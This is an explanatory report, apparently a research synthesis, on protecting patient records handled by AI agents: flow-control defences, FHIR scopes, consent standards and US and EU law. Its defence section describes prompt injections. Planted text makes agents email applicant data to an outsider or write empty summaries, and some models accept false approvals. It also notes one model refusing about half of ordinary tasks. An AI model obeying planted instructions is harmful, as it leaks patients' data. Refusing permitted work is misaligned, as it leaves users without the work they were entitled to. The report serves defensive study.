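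Vestel calls a prompt "a request, not a control." A developer can tell the agent to ignore instructions in records, but the model may not comply.

### Checking labels before data leaves

Information-flow control uses ordinary software outside the model to check disclosures. The software labels each piece of data, applies the same restrictions to anything derived from it, and checks the label before a tool sends anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes access control as a gate that only allows or denies access, whereas flow control tracks the data afterwards. It recommends using both.

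A label can be a list of the people allowed to read the data. When an agent combines two sources, only people on both lists may read the result, as a worked example in *Flowsh* (2026) shows. For the letter to Patient 123's employer, the labels might be:

```
readers(prescriptions) = {patient, doctor, nurse}
readers(appointment)   = {patient, doctor, nurse, employer}

readers(letter) = readers(prescriptions) ∩ readers(appointment)
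                = {patient, doctor, nurse}
```

A common rule, set out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), is that a tool may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it:

```
recipients ⊆ readers(letter)
```

The employer is not on the letter's list, so the software blocks the letter. It would do so even if the letter said only that Patient 123 attended, because the model read her prescriptions before writing and the software cannot determine which words depend on them. The doctor could start again with an agent that reads only the appointment, or someone with authority could check the letter and relax its label (declassification).

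Labels can also record whether data comes from a trusted source. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) treats an email from outside as untrusted. Once the email's text has influenced an agent, the software can block the agent from taking consequential actions, such as sending a message.

#### Keeping restricted data away from the planner

Without declassification, labels can only become stricter, so an agent that reads widely may soon be unable to send anything. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates this problem, known as label creep, in teams of agents. Confining the sensitive tools to a few agents helped, as did dividing the work among more agents, though adding agents could greatly increase the number of connections to monitor. No arrangement reliably prevented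 label creep, so the paper argues that such systems also need declassification.

CaMeL and FIDES, two of the best-known designs, keep some data hidden from the model that chooses the actions. In CaMeL, one model receives the user's request but not the data, and writes a short program to carry out the request. Another model, which has no tools, extracts the values the program needs from the untrusted data. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, stores untrusted data under variable names. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents, or have an isolated model answer a narrow question about them, such as whether an email requests a meeting.

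#### How well these defences work

The table compares agents with and without each defence. It counts an attack as successful if the agent did what the planted text instructed.

| Defence and model | Successful attacks, without and with it | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 152 and 0 | 70–99% and 41–59%, depending on the type of task |
| CaMeL, GPT-4.1 | 36.1% and 0.5% | 78.4% and 38.1% |
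| CaMeL, GPT-5.5 | 0% and 0% | 86.6% and 73.2% |
| CaMeL, Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% and 0% | 91.1% and 84.4% |

The CaMeL results come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which divided each task among several agents. The completion rates for Claude Fable 5 leave out the tasks it refused, about half of the total.

The newer models lost fewer tasks under CaMeL, but they also resisted most or all of the attacks without it. GPT-5.5 completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks with CaMeL, although no attack had succeeded without it. CaMeL could still help against other attacks, because Peters-Gill and colleagues used a fixed set. They point to a larger exercise in which attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model tested. A hospital using CaMeL would be accepting fewer completed tasks in return for protection against attacks that nobody has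 tried yet.

Other tests show larger drops in task completion. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, keeps the labels on data that an agent saves, so an untrusted account number is still treated as untrusted the next day. With label checks, at most 0.2% of attacks succeeded, but the agents completed 29% of ordinary single-request tasks, down from 53%. Most of the loss came from tasks that required an agent to act on outside information. Flow control also costs money. For agents that use a web browser, *SPIDES* (2026) puts it at $0.37 to $1.42 per task, about twice the cost without it.

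The CaMeL experiments also left out rules about who may receive which data, so they did not test the kind of check that would stop the letter to the employer. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* tested privacy more directly. In one scenario, a man's former wife tried to obtain his mental-health diagnosis from someone else's assistant. The paper's software kept leaks of sensitive items to between 0% and 3.3% across tests. Agents using it completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, close to the 75.9% for the best alternative defence.

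That scenario was fictional, and the flow-control tests of FIDES, CaMeL and SPA used simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, not clinical records. Clinical work could be harder for these systems. Most tasks that failed under CaMeL did so because the model had to write its plan before it saw the data, but PhysicianBench agents chose many of their searches after reading earlier results. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), most defences against planted instructions cannot support tasks where the agent's next action depends on what it reads.

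#### Attacks that remain possible

Protecting each agent separately may not protect the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent retrieved the text, and a coordinating agent included it in a request to a third agent, which handled notifications. Although CaMeL was protecting each agent, the third treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. When the researchers made the agents send data separately from instructions, no attack in their tests succeeded, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, to 66%.

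Planted text can also change the content of a message that the rules allow. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the isolated model write an empty summary. In a hospital, a summary might go to the right doctor but leave out Patient 123's penicillin allergy.

### Controls in front of the FHIR server

A hospital can also place a gateway between its agents and its FHIR server, as Vestel's HealthClaw Guardrails does. The program applies four measures.

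The gateway redacts data before the agent reads it. It reduces names to initials, masks identifiers, removes addresses and shortens dates of birth to the year. But this redaction leaves Patient 123's prescriptions in place, so the agent could still mention the antiretroviral to her employer. Vestel acknowledges that a rare diagnosis or an unusual sequence of dates could identify a patient. A hospital would also have to deal with names in clinic notes, and exempt some tasks from redaction, such as confirming a telephone number.

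The gateway records every read and write in an audit trail that names the agent, the resource and the time, which is more informative than a log that shows only the doctor's name. The entries contain no health information, so a hospital can safely give them to a reviewer. However, someone has to examine them, and they show that the agent read the prescription but not whether it later put the drug in a letter. The trail can also have faults, such as a bug Vestel reports in which a failed audit write cancelled the agent's change but the reply still reported success.

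An agent needs a separate, short-lived credential to change the record. SMART version 2 can already grant permission to read without permission to write, so the extra credential mainly helps with agents that need both. It makes each change a distinct event that the hospital can review. Vestel says that the credential would not stop a determined attacker by itself. It also does not check whether the new entry is correct or discloses too much.

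Finally, a person must approve important actions. Approval for a telephone call or a submitted form goes through a separate channel that the agent's tools cannot use. Changes to clinical records have weaker protection, as Vestel documents. The gateway accepts a line in the request as evidence that a person confirmed the change, but the software that sends the request could add that line itself.

Even a secure approval step depends on people paying attention, and Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to "confirmation fatigue". When CareAgents fills in a form for a new doctor, the patient must confirm each medicine and allergy separately, and the app never treats an empty allergy list as proof that the patient has no allergies. These safeguards make a dangerous omission less likely, but a patient with twenty medicines may stop reading before the end.

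A gateway protects only the traffic that passes through it. If the agent can send email or search the web directly, the hospital needs controls on those tools too. An agent that has the FHIR server's real address and a valid token could also bypass the gateway, so HealthClaw Guardrails hides the address.

### When the data reaches a consumer AI company

In the United States, the legal protection for a record depends largely on who holds it and on whose behalf. If a hospital hires a company to run an agent for its doctors, HIPAA continues to apply, because the company handles patient data for the hospital and is therefore a "business associate" as defined in HHS's *Does HIPAA require a covered entity or its EHR system developer*.

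The rules change if Patient 123 sends her record to her own assistant. According to HHS's *FAQs* (2019), HIPAA no longer protects data that an app receives at the patient's direction, unless the app's developer is a business associate or is covered by HIPAA, as hospitals and health insurers are. HHS applies this guidance only as far as it is consistent with a 2020 court order, according to its *The access right, health apps, & APIs*.

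The hospital is not liable under HIPAA for what an independent app later does with the data (Inside Privacy, *HHS Clarifies HIPAA Liability for EHR System Developers*). The information-blocking rules may also limit its freedom to refuse the transfer. More patients can now send their records to such apps. OpenAI began offering ChatGPT Health to adults in the United States in July 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI once again makes the case for giving ChatGPT your health records*), and athenahealth's patients can connect their records to Claude.

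Outside HIPAA, the main federal regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law. Its Health Breach Notification Rule also covers health apps. The FTC has brought cases accusing the online therapy company BetterHelp and the discount service GoodRx of sharing users' health data with companies such as Meta and Google without permission. *Telehealth companies keep exposing their customers' medical data. What should they do?* (Perrone, 2026) reports a newer lawsuit against Hims & Hers, which disputes the claims. The FTC has a stronger case when a company breaks its promises than when the company's terms openly allow it to keep health data or use the data to train models.

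State law varies. Utah, for example, has a law on the data that mental-health chatbots collect, according to *ai therapy apps and your privacy* (Moen, 2026), a guide from an app maker. A bill in Congress would ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems, but it was only a proposal when *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described it.

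According to Vestel, a company that holds a copy outside HIPAA might sell it to advertisers, or the copy might reach an insurer. Federal law prevents health insurers from setting terms based on existing conditions, but this ban does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Vestel considers training the hardest use to reverse, because a company can delete a stored record but cannot undo its effect on a trained model. Consumer and business versions of an assistant often have different terms on training, so Patient 123 should check her version's terms before she connects her record.

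## Which terms of a patient's consent cannot be written as scopes?

Patients often want to control more than which kinds of record an application may read. Suppose Patient 123 takes her buprenorphine for opioid dependence, and her clinic wants an AI assistant to read her record before her next appointment. She agrees to this:

> The clinic's assistant may use my laboratory results and medicines to prepare for tomorrow's visit. It may not see my addiction treatment, tell my insurer anything, use my data to train a model, or keep a copy for more than 30 days. In an emergency, a doctor may see everything.

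The table translates her consent into scopes, one clause at a time.

| Clause | Closest scope | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's assistant may use | None | Partly expressible | The token belongs to one registered application, but the scope does not name it |
| my laboratory results | `patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory` | Expressible | Certified US servers must support this category |
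| and medicines | `patient/MedicationRequest.rs` | Expressible | The scope covers all her prescriptions |
| to prepare for tomorrow's visit | None | Not expressible | Scopes have no field for a purpose or a date |
| It may not see my addiction treatment | None | Partly expressible | The clinic can leave out whole types of record, but cannot reliably remove one prescription |
| tell my insurer anything | None | Not expressible | This would happen after the assistant has the data |
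| use my data to train a model | None | Not expressible | The same |
| or keep a copy for more than 30 days | None | Not expressible | A token's expiry does not affect copies |
| In an emergency, a doctor may see everything | `patient/*.rs` | Partly expressible | A scope can cover everything, but not only in an emergency |

Only the two clauses that name a kind of record can be fully written as scopes. A token with both scopes would break another clause by letting the assistant read the buprenorphine prescription, which is part of the treatment the patient wants to hide.

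### Why scopes cannot exclude a record

Muslim and Grégoire (2026), in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, model a patient's consent as a set of directives with three parts each:

```
C = ⟨grantee, target, effect⟩
```

A patient's consent names a clinician as the grantee, a record or a whole episode of care as the target, and either "permit" or "deny" as the effect. A SMART scope describes only the target and the permitted actions. The grantee comes from the application's registration, and the effect is always "permit".

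Patient 123's consent needs a "deny". If L is her laboratory results, M is her prescriptions and A is everything about her addiction treatment, she wants to share L and M without A:

```
(L ∪ M) \ A
```

Because scopes combine by union, the two in the table grant L ∪ M, and no additional scope can take the buprenorphine away.

The clinic could instead replace the prescription scope with a narrower one that lists the permitted drugs. With drug names in place of the real codes, it would look like this:

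```
patient/MedicationRequest.rs?code=antiretroviral
```

US certification does not require servers to support this condition. On a server that supports it, someone has to keep the list up to date. If her doctor started her on a blood-pressure tablet last week and nobody added it, the assistant would leave it out of its summary.

The clinic could also name the forbidden drug:

```
patient/MedicationRequest.rs?code:not=buprenorphine
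```

The `:not` part is a search modifier, and HL7 classes modifiers as experimental in scopes. Even a server that supports them can release the wrong data. Suppose the clinic uses a separate scope to exclude naltrexone, another addiction medicine:

```
patient/MedicationRequest.rs?code:not=buprenorphine
patient/MedicationRequest.rs?code:not=naltrexone
```

The first scope covers naltrexone and the second covers buprenorphine, so the assistant can read both. To exclude both drugs, the clinic would have to join the two conditions with `&` in one scope. FHIR's `:not` also matches resources that have no code, so the assistant could still read a buprenorphine prescription entered as plain text.

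A third option is for the clinic to define a custom scope, such as `__no-addiction-data`, which HL7 allows if the name begins with two underscores. However, a server that did not recognise the scope could drop it and grant the rest. Dropping an unknown scope is safe when it grants access, but this one restricts access, so the agent could then read the addiction data.

*Proposal 005* (Mandel, 2026), an experimental addition to the Permission Tickets draft, addresses almost the same wish as Patient 123's: "Share my record with this app, but not my substance-use history." It puts the exclusion in a separate field outside the scopes. A server that cannot apply the exclusion must reject the whole request.

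### Sensitive subjects cross resource types

The server also has to know which records are about addiction. Patient 123's treatment could appear in her prescriptions, laboratory results (as drug tests), clinic note, counselling appointments and insurance claims. Both kinds of record she agreed to share can contain information she wants to hide.

A drug code alone does not show whether a record is sensitive, because another patient might take buprenorphine for pain. Someone has to decide which records are sensitive, and other HL7 standards provide labels for recording that decision. Under Mandel's proposal, servers withhold the data when the classification is uncertain. This protects Patient 123, but it might also hide the other patient's pain treatment from an assistant that needs to know about it.

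Sometimes only part of a resource is sensitive, but scopes cover whole resources. In an example from HL7's draft *Fine Grain Patient Access*, separate software in front of the FHIR server removes patients' addresses and dates of birth from each reply. This filtering works for fields with a fixed place in the resource, but not for a sentence about buprenorphine within a note.

### Purpose and timing

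The assistant would use the same two scopes to prepare for a visit or to collect data for marketing. When the clinic launches the assistant, the `fhirContext` field in the launch context can identify tomorrow's appointment as the visit to prepare for, but this does not narrow the access that the token grants.

Two scopes affect how long access lasts. An application that requests `online_access` gets a refresh token that works while the user is online. With `offline_access`, the refresh token works as long as the server and the user allow. Neither scope includes a date. The clinic can come close to Patient 123's wish by launching the assistant shortly before the visit and refusing both scopes. If the clinic follows HL7's advice on token lifetimes, the assistant will lose access within an hour.

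### Emergencies

A scope cannot depend on whether there is an emergency. Record systems usually handle emergencies with a "break the glass" function, which lets a clinician open restricted records after giving a reason. *Moving Toward Computable Consent* (2025), a review by The Sequoia Project, a US health data exchange group, reports that this function usually works only within one system or organisation, so a doctor at another hospital might not be able to use it. Experts also disagree on whether it should override a restriction that the patient requested. Patient 123's consent settles this in her case, because it allows a doctor to see everything in an emergency.

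Muslim and Grégoire propose a narrower form of emergency access. The clinician's request includes readings from medical devices, such as heart rate and blood oxygen. Software uses these to infer the patient's condition and releases only the relevant records. In simulations with synthetic data, this removed most of the irrelevant information and kept what was clinically essential. In a real emergency, however, an important fact may be in a record that seems irrelevant. If Patient 123 arrived unconscious after a car accident, the clinician would need to know that she takes buprenorphine, because it can interfere with opioid painkillers, but her heart rate would not reveal it.

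The assistant should not be able to declare an emergency itself, because it might accept a false claim of an emergency as easily as some models accepted false claims of approval in the tests by Lee and colleagues.

### After the assistant has the data

The clauses about the insurer, training and copies all concern what happens after the server has released the data. Suppose Patient 123 changes her mind two days after the visit:

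1. On Monday morning, the assistant reads her laboratory results and prescriptions and writes a summary for her doctor. An hour later, its token expires.
2. On Wednesday, she withdraws her consent. The authorisation server refuses to issue new tokens, but the assistant still has its copy and the summary is still in her chart.
3. Thirty days after the visit, the FHIR server has nothing left to do. Only the company or clinic that runs the assistant can delete the copy.

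The 30-day clause is also ambiguous. The clinic may have to keep the summary for years as part of her medical record, so the consent should specify that the limit applies to the assistant's own copy.

She would probably also object if the assistant inferred her addiction from a drug test. The clinic could forbid such inferences, but the server can only withhold some of the data that would support them.

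The Argonaut Project's *Permission Ticket Architecture* (2026), the main part of the draft that also contains Mandel's proposal, describes scopes as "technical access boundaries". A ticket can contain much more than a scope, but the draft leaves later use, retention and redisclosure to the law and the rules of the network in which the application operates.

### Which terms a better access rule could enforce

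Some of these gaps come from the scope language. HL7's *Data Access Policies* describes richer rules that can deny access and can depend on the purpose of the request, the requester's organisation and location, and the sensitivity of the data. But no access rule can control what an assistant does with data it already has.

| Term | Could a richer rule express it? | What could the FHIR server enforce? |
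|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Yes | It could check the stated purpose, but not how the assistant uses the data |
| No addiction treatment | Yes | It could withhold the records that someone has classified correctly |
| Emergency access | Yes | It could require a clinician to declare an emergency, and then log the access |
| No inference | Only as a duty on the recipient | It could withhold clues |
| No disclosure to the insurer, training or old copies | Only as a duty on the recipient | Nothing after release |
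| Withdrawal | Yes | It could refuse new requests, but not recall copies |

If the clinic runs the assistant on its own computers, the clinic can itself delete the copies and block messages to the insurer, but it mostly has to rely on a contract and the law if an outside company runs the assistant.

### Addiction records under US law

HIPAA lets Patient 123's doctor share her record for treatment without her permission. A stricter federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 2 ("Part 2"), generally requires written consent to share records from addiction treatment programmes. HHS revised it in February 2024 and began civil enforcement on 16 February 2026, with penalties in line with HIPAA's.

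Whether Part 2 protects a record depends largely on who created it. eCFR's *Confidentiality of Substance Use Disorder Patient Records* covers federally assisted programmes that provide, and present themselves as providing, addiction diagnosis, treatment or referral. In a general hospital, it covers only specialist addiction units and staff. If an addiction clinic prescribed Patient 123's buprenorphine, the prescription is probably a Part 2 record. If her primary care doctor prescribed it, it probably is not, even though the two MedicationRequest resources could contain the same drug, dose and code. Her doctor can also write about her addiction treatment in a clinic note without making the note a Part 2 record.

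#### What the consent must contain

eCFR's *Uses and Disclosures With Patient Consent* requires a Part 2 consent to name the patient, the people or groups who may disclose the information, and those who may receive it. The consent must also describe the information and each purpose, give an expiry date or event, and explain how the patient can withdraw. A scope covers only the description of the information. The launch context identifies the patient, and the access token identifies the application and has its own expiry, but SMART supplies neither the purpose nor the right to withdraw.

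But Part 2 also allows very broad consent. Since the revision, a patient can give a single consent for all future treatment, payment and health care operations. It can describe the recipients as generally as "my treating providers" and health plans, and give the expiry as "none". If Patient 123 had signed such a consent, her addiction clinic could share her records with her insurer.

A hospital that receives records under this broad consent does not have to keep them apart from its other records, and can usually pass them on as HIPAA allows. But no matter who holds the records, nobody may use them in legal proceedings against the patient without her specific consent or a court order. A hospital that mixes them with its other records may find this ban hard to follow, because a request made under a prescription scope will return both kinds.

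Addiction counselling notes have extra protection if the counsellor keeps them separate from the rest of the record. With some exceptions, the treatment programme needs consent specifically for these notes and cannot combine it with consent for anything else. A server that stored them as ordinary documents would release them under `patient/DocumentReference.rs` along with the patient's other documents.

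#### Disclosure and withdrawal

When a programme discloses records with the patient's consent, it must send a notice about the restrictions and either a copy of the consent or a clear explanation of what it covers. A scope has no place for the notice or the consent information. If an assistant saves the prescription but discards the notice, another agent that later receives the data may have no indication that restrictions apply.

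The patient can withdraw consent in writing, except where someone has already acted on it. A programme that knows about the withdrawal may not make further disclosures based on that consent. Like the access rule, the law cannot undo a disclosure that has already happened.

Patient 123 has more control over what her insurer learns. She can ask an addiction programme to restrict what it discloses, though the programme can usually refuse. It must agree to keep records from her health plan if she has paid for the treatment in full and the disclosure would be for payment or health care operations, unless another law requires the disclosure. HIPAA has a similar rule for other providers, according to The Sequoia Project. If the insurer pays for her buprenorphine, it will learn about the drug from the claim, even if the assistant doesn't disclose it.

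Part 2 also lets a programme give information to a company that provides services such as data processing, if the company needs it for that work and agrees in writing to follow the regulation. An AI supplier could qualify, so an addiction clinic might be able to use an assistant without asking each patient for consent. The supplier's duties would then come from the agreement and the regulation, not from the token.

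#### Emergencies and refusals

Part 2 allows disclosure to medical staff in a medical emergency where the patient cannot consent, but only "to the extent necessary". The programme must immediately record who received the information, who disclosed it, when, and the nature of the emergency. Patient 123's own clause is broader, because it lets a doctor see everything.

The regulation also restricts how a programme can refuse a request. The programme may explain that federal rules protect addiction records in general, but it may not say that they protect a particular patient's records. An error message such as "addiction records withheld" would therefore break the rule.

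### State rules on minors and reproductive care

The Sequoia Project reports that many states' laws also require specific consent to disclose information about subjects such as reproductive health, HIV, mental health or genetic tests. Whether a disclosure is legal can depend on who collected the data, who will receive it, for what purpose, and whether it belongs to a specially protected type. A scope expresses only part of the last condition.

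In one of its examples, a primary care doctor in California diagnoses a substance use disorder. The doctor can generally share the diagnosis for treatment without the patient's authorisation. An addiction medicine specialist generally needs the patient's consent to share the same diagnosis, except in emergencies. If the patient also tells a non-profit housing service, that organisation might face no legal restriction on sharing it.

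Minors may control only part of their own records. Depending on the state, a 16-year-old might decide who sees her contraceptive prescriptions while her mother controls the rest of her record. Sharing the full record could then require permission from both. In a SMART launch, normally only the person who has signed in authorises access. If the mother connects a health app to her daughter's record with `patient/MedicationRequest.rs`, the scope covers the contraceptive prescriptions too, and the server has to withhold them through its own permissions.

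Part 2 has similar rules for addiction treatment. If state law lets a minor seek treatment without a parent's consent, only the minor can consent to disclosure, even to a parent. If state law requires a parent's consent for the treatment, the minor and the parent must both sign the consent to disclosure. An exception applies when the minor cannot make a rational decision and telling the parent could reduce a serious threat to someone's life or health.

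Even the form of the consent varies. California requires an authorisation to be handwritten or in at least 14-point type. The Sequoia Project estimates that a national service might have to meet hundreds of such requirements. An organisation that cannot separate the affected records may have to apply the strictest rule to all its data.

### The European right to restrict access

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025), which created the European Health Data Space, will give patients more direct control. Article 8, as reproduced in Ringholm's *Right of natural persons to restrict access*, lets people restrict health professionals' access to all or parts of their electronic health data, and requires that they be told a restriction could affect their care. The European Parliament's summary, *European Health Data Space*, adds that patients can grant a provider of their choice access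 to all or part of the data.

The regulation is in force, but according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025), it only starts to apply on 26 March 2027, with some parts following in 2029, 2031 and 2035.

Under Article 8, health professionals should not be able to see that a patient has restricted access. A server therefore cannot reply "access denied" only for restricted records. A general warning that results may be incomplete, like the one on Epic's server, would not reveal which patients have restricted access.

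### What patients want to withhold

Most people seem to want their doctors to share records, but worry about who else will see them. In surveys collected by The Sequoia Project, 89% of people wanted their doctors to exchange information electronically (Commonwealth Fund, 2008), and 81% of patients favoured more access for patients and providers (Pew, 2021). In a 2019 federal survey, 84% were confident that their records were safe from unauthorised viewing, but 66% were concerned about privacy when providers exchanged them electronically.

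Patient 123's clause about her insurer reflects a common worry. In a 2006 survey by the Markle Foundation, 55% of people were concerned about insurers seeing their health information, 56% about employers seeing it and 77% about its use in marketing. The survey is old, and it measured general concerns rather than which records people would hide.

The trial that Ivanova and colleagues describe is better evidence of what patients do, because its participants could restrict their own records. Fewer than half did. The trial was small, but it suggests that many patients will use such controls and that others may not need them.

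These figures do not measure whether people understand permission screens. In the study by Wu and colleagues, participants usually agreed to share data that they mistakenly believed the task needed. Patients may make the same mistake, since few will know which records an assistant needs to prepare for a visit.

A screen built from scopes would not let Patient 123 hide her buprenorphine while sharing her other medicines. SMART Permission Tickets' *Constraint* recommends "One screen choice, one scope", where each choice is a kind of record, such as immunisations or laboratory results. She could either tick the box for prescriptions, which would share the buprenorphine too, or leave it empty, which would hide all her medicines.

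More detailed controls can also mislead people. Muslim and Grégoire describe a patient who tries to keep outside specialists from seeing a record by blocking a department. The rule is valid but may fail to block them because of how the software matches it. Their system checks each new directive for conflicts with existing ones before it takes effect. A language model could help by turning a patient's own words into rules, but Muslim and Grégoire warn that it might misinterpret those words and produce a valid rule with the wrong effect, which the server would enforce as written.

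### The case for simpler choices

A patient at a clinic's front desk may have only a minute to read a consent form. The Sequoia Project notes that people need to understand how organisations exchange data before they can judge what to withhold. Nine clauses like Patient 123's could be too much for many patients, while a choice between sharing and not sharing is easy to explain.

Withholding data can also be dangerous, as when an AI assistant suggests a sedative without knowing that the patient takes buprenorphine. Clinicians worry that they will be held responsible for harm they could have prevented with the full record. Many would like to know when something is missing so they can ask the patient about it. In the EU, Article 8 of the European Health Data Space Regulation prevents clinicians from being told that a patient has restricted access. In the United States, 42 CFR Part 2 limits what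 an addiction programme can reveal.

But an all-or-nothing choice can lead to even less sharing. *From Fragmentation to Trust* (Reese and Day, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient, Maria, who has just come home from hospital. Her husband needs to see her medicines and care plan, but she does not want him to learn about sensitive care she received before they met. The hospital only lets her share her whole record or none of it, so she shares none, and he has to look after her without the information. The Sequoia Project suggests that real patients make similar choices, and that some avoid care or hide facts from their doctors. It also cites anecdotal evidence that organisations withhold more data than patients' wishes require, because they cannot separate the sensitive parts. Neither source measures how often any of this happens.

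Clinical safety is still a problem even with finer controls. HL7's *Beyond the Consent Form* (2026) reports that Shift, a group working on the sharing of sensitive data, is still considering what should happen when a hidden medicine could cause a drug interaction, and how software that advises clinicians should behave. The group is building a test system with synthetic data so that organisations can try different rules before applying them to patients.

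A clinic could simplify the choice by preparing a few common options. Patient 123 might see a single button for "visit preparation without addiction treatment", with a short warning about drug interactions. Clinicians and privacy staff would decide in advance which records that option covers. Her doctor, who knows about the buprenorphine, would then have to check any medicine the assistant suggested.

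## What other standards can carry the rest of a patient's consent?

Several standards can record parts of Patient 123's consent that scopes leave out, such as the purpose of access and the exclusion of her addiction treatment, but only some of them make a server act on those terms.

| Mechanism | What it records | What it makes a server enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Consent resource | Who may use which data, for what purpose and until when | Nothing by itself |
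| Security labels | How sensitive a resource is, and on what subject | Nothing by itself |
| IHE Privacy Consent on FHIR | The consent decision, in the access token | Recipient, purpose and exclusions, when it issues a token and when it returns data |
| Scalable Consent Management | New consents, withdrawals and each use of a consent | Current consent records, whenever a consent changes |
| Permission resource | General access rules and duties for recipients | Nothing by itself |
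| SMART Permission Tickets | Whose data a client may receive, and within what limits | Those limits, when it issues a token and when it returns data |

### The Consent resource

FHIR has a resource type, Consent, for a patient's permissions and prohibitions. It may simply point to a scanned form, or it may contain rules that software can apply. In the draft of FHIR Release 6 (R6), as described in HL7's *Resource Consent*, much of Patient 123's consent would look like this, in shortened form:

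```
{
  "resourceType": "Consent",
  "status": "active",
  "subject": {"reference": "Patient/123"},
  "decision": "deny",
  "provision": [
    {
      "period": {"end": "2026-12-08"},
      "actor": [{"reference": "Device/clinic-assistant"}],
      "purpose": ["TREAT"],
      "resourceType": ["Observation", "MedicationRequest"],
      "provision": [{"securityLabel": ["ETH"]}]
    },
    {
      "actor": [{"reference": "Group/doctors"}],
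      "purpose": ["BTG"]
    }
  ]
}
```

The `decision` field sets the default, which here is to deny access. Each outer provision is an exception that permits access. The provision nested inside the first one is an exception to that permission, so it denies access. `ETH` is the code for substance-use information, and `BTG` stands for "break the glass".

A request matches a provision only if it meets every condition in that provision. If a condition lists several values, matching one is enough. If the assistant requests the antiretroviral prescription for treatment, the request matches the first provision and the answer is yes. If it requests the buprenorphine prescription and that prescription is labelled `ETH`, the request also matches the nested provision and the answer is no.

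A working version would need more provisions, because this default also locks out Patient 123's own doctor except in an emergency. The order of the provisions also matters, because the first one that matches a request takes precedence. If the clinic later added a provision at the top that let the assistant read all prescriptions, the assistant could read the buprenorphine prescription.

A Consent resource is less precise than a scope in one respect. Its provisions can select data by resource type, profile, clinical code, date or label, but not by a category such as `laboratory`. The example therefore covers all of her observations. To limit it to laboratory results, the clinic would have to name a profile for them or list the codes.

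HL7 leaves enforcement to other systems. It also points out that the consent itself needs protection, because a rule that hides addiction treatment suggests that the patient has had some. Organisations therefore often exchange only part of a patient's consent.

R6 is not final. HL7 published *R6 Ballot (2nd Full Ballot)* (2026) in July and is certain that another ballot will follow. Many guides still use Release 4, where a Consent resource has only one top-level provision and no rule for requests that match no provision.

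#### Rules about AI

*Consent About AI* (Moehrke, 2026) shows how a Release 4 Consent resource could permit or refuse particular uses of AI. The guide is an experimental draft from August 2026 that HL7 has not endorsed, and it relies mainly on purpose-of-use codes, including `TREATDS` for clinical decision support and `MLTRAINING` for training a model. Patient 123's clinic could permit decision support and refuse model training.

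This works only if the program fetching the data declares its purpose accurately. Moehrke replies that health systems already rely on the same trust for other kinds of access. But even an accurate declaration does not stop an agent's operator from training on the records later.

A consent can also name a specific AI system, which FHIR represents as a Device. A new version of the model counts as a new Device, so the consent needs a new rule for it. The server must also attribute each request to the right Device, which it cannot do if the agent reuses a doctor's token.

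Finally, a permission can carry a "limit", such as a duty to remove identifiers before training. The hospital should release the data only if it trusts the recipient to comply. A limit can contain coded duties, labels and the names of fields to remove, but it has no field for a length of time, so Patient 123's 30-day limit on copies would need its own code.

### Security labels

The rule about addiction treatment depends on a label in the metadata of each resource. For the buprenorphine prescription, the labels might be:

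```
{
  "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
  "meta": {"security": [{"code": "R"}, {"code": "OPIOIDUD"}]}
}
```

`R` means "restricted", a confidentiality level between `N` (normal) and `V` (very restricted). `OPIOIDUD` identifies the subject as opioid misuse. Other labels can specify handling rules.

Clinicians rarely have time to add such codes by hand, so a hospital can use a labelling service, which compares the clinical codes in a resource with lists of sensitive diagnoses, drugs and tests, and attaches the matching labels. It can run when the hospital stores a resource or just before the server releases it. Stored labels make searches faster but become outdated if the hospital changes its lists.

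Servers also have to interpret the codes in the same way. `OPIOIDUD` is a narrower category within `ETH`, so a rule against `ETH` should cover it. But HL7's draft extends a refusal to codes higher in the hierarchy. That suits confidentiality levels, since a refusal of restricted data should include very restricted data. Applied literally to subject codes, it would miss `OPIOIDUD`, which sits below `ETH`. An earlier HL7 definition of the Permission resource avoids the problem by treating confidentiality levels and subject codes differently.

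### Consent decisions in an access token

IHE (Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise) publishes guides for using existing standards together. IHE's *Privacy Consent on FHIR (PCF)* adds a consent check to the ordinary OAuth process. If Patient 123's clinic used it, the sequence would be:

1. The assistant requests an access token, giving the patient, the scopes and the purpose.
2. The authorisation server checks the application and any user, as it would without PCF. If either fails, it refuses the request before looking at any consent.
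3. A consent component searches a registry for Patient 123's consents. If there are none, it uses the clinic's default policy.
4. It compares the consent with the request and decides to refuse, to permit, or to permit with filtering.
5. The authorisation server combines this decision with its own and attaches the result to the token. Scopes can express part of the result, and a "residual" rule holds the rest, such as the exclusion of `ETH`.
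6. The assistant sends its search with the token.
7. An enforcement component in front of the FHIR server reads the rule, fetches the results, removes any that the rule excludes and returns the others.

Unlike a scope, the residual rule can take data away. In one of IHE's examples, the token gives general access to a patient's record, while the residual rule limits the results to data of normal confidentiality. In another, only one named practitioner may see psychiatric data. If an authorised clinician declares an emergency, the token gives `BTG` as its purpose and IHE leaves out the residual rule, so the server filters nothing.

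A product can support PCF without being able to exclude addiction treatment, because IHE divides the features into levels:

| Level | Terms a patient can set |
|---|---|
| Basic | Overall policy, expiry date, named recipients, and use for treatment, payment or operations |
| Intermediate | Dates of the data, particular resources, their author, a related visit, and other purposes such as a research project |
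| Advanced | Sensitive subjects and levels of confidentiality |

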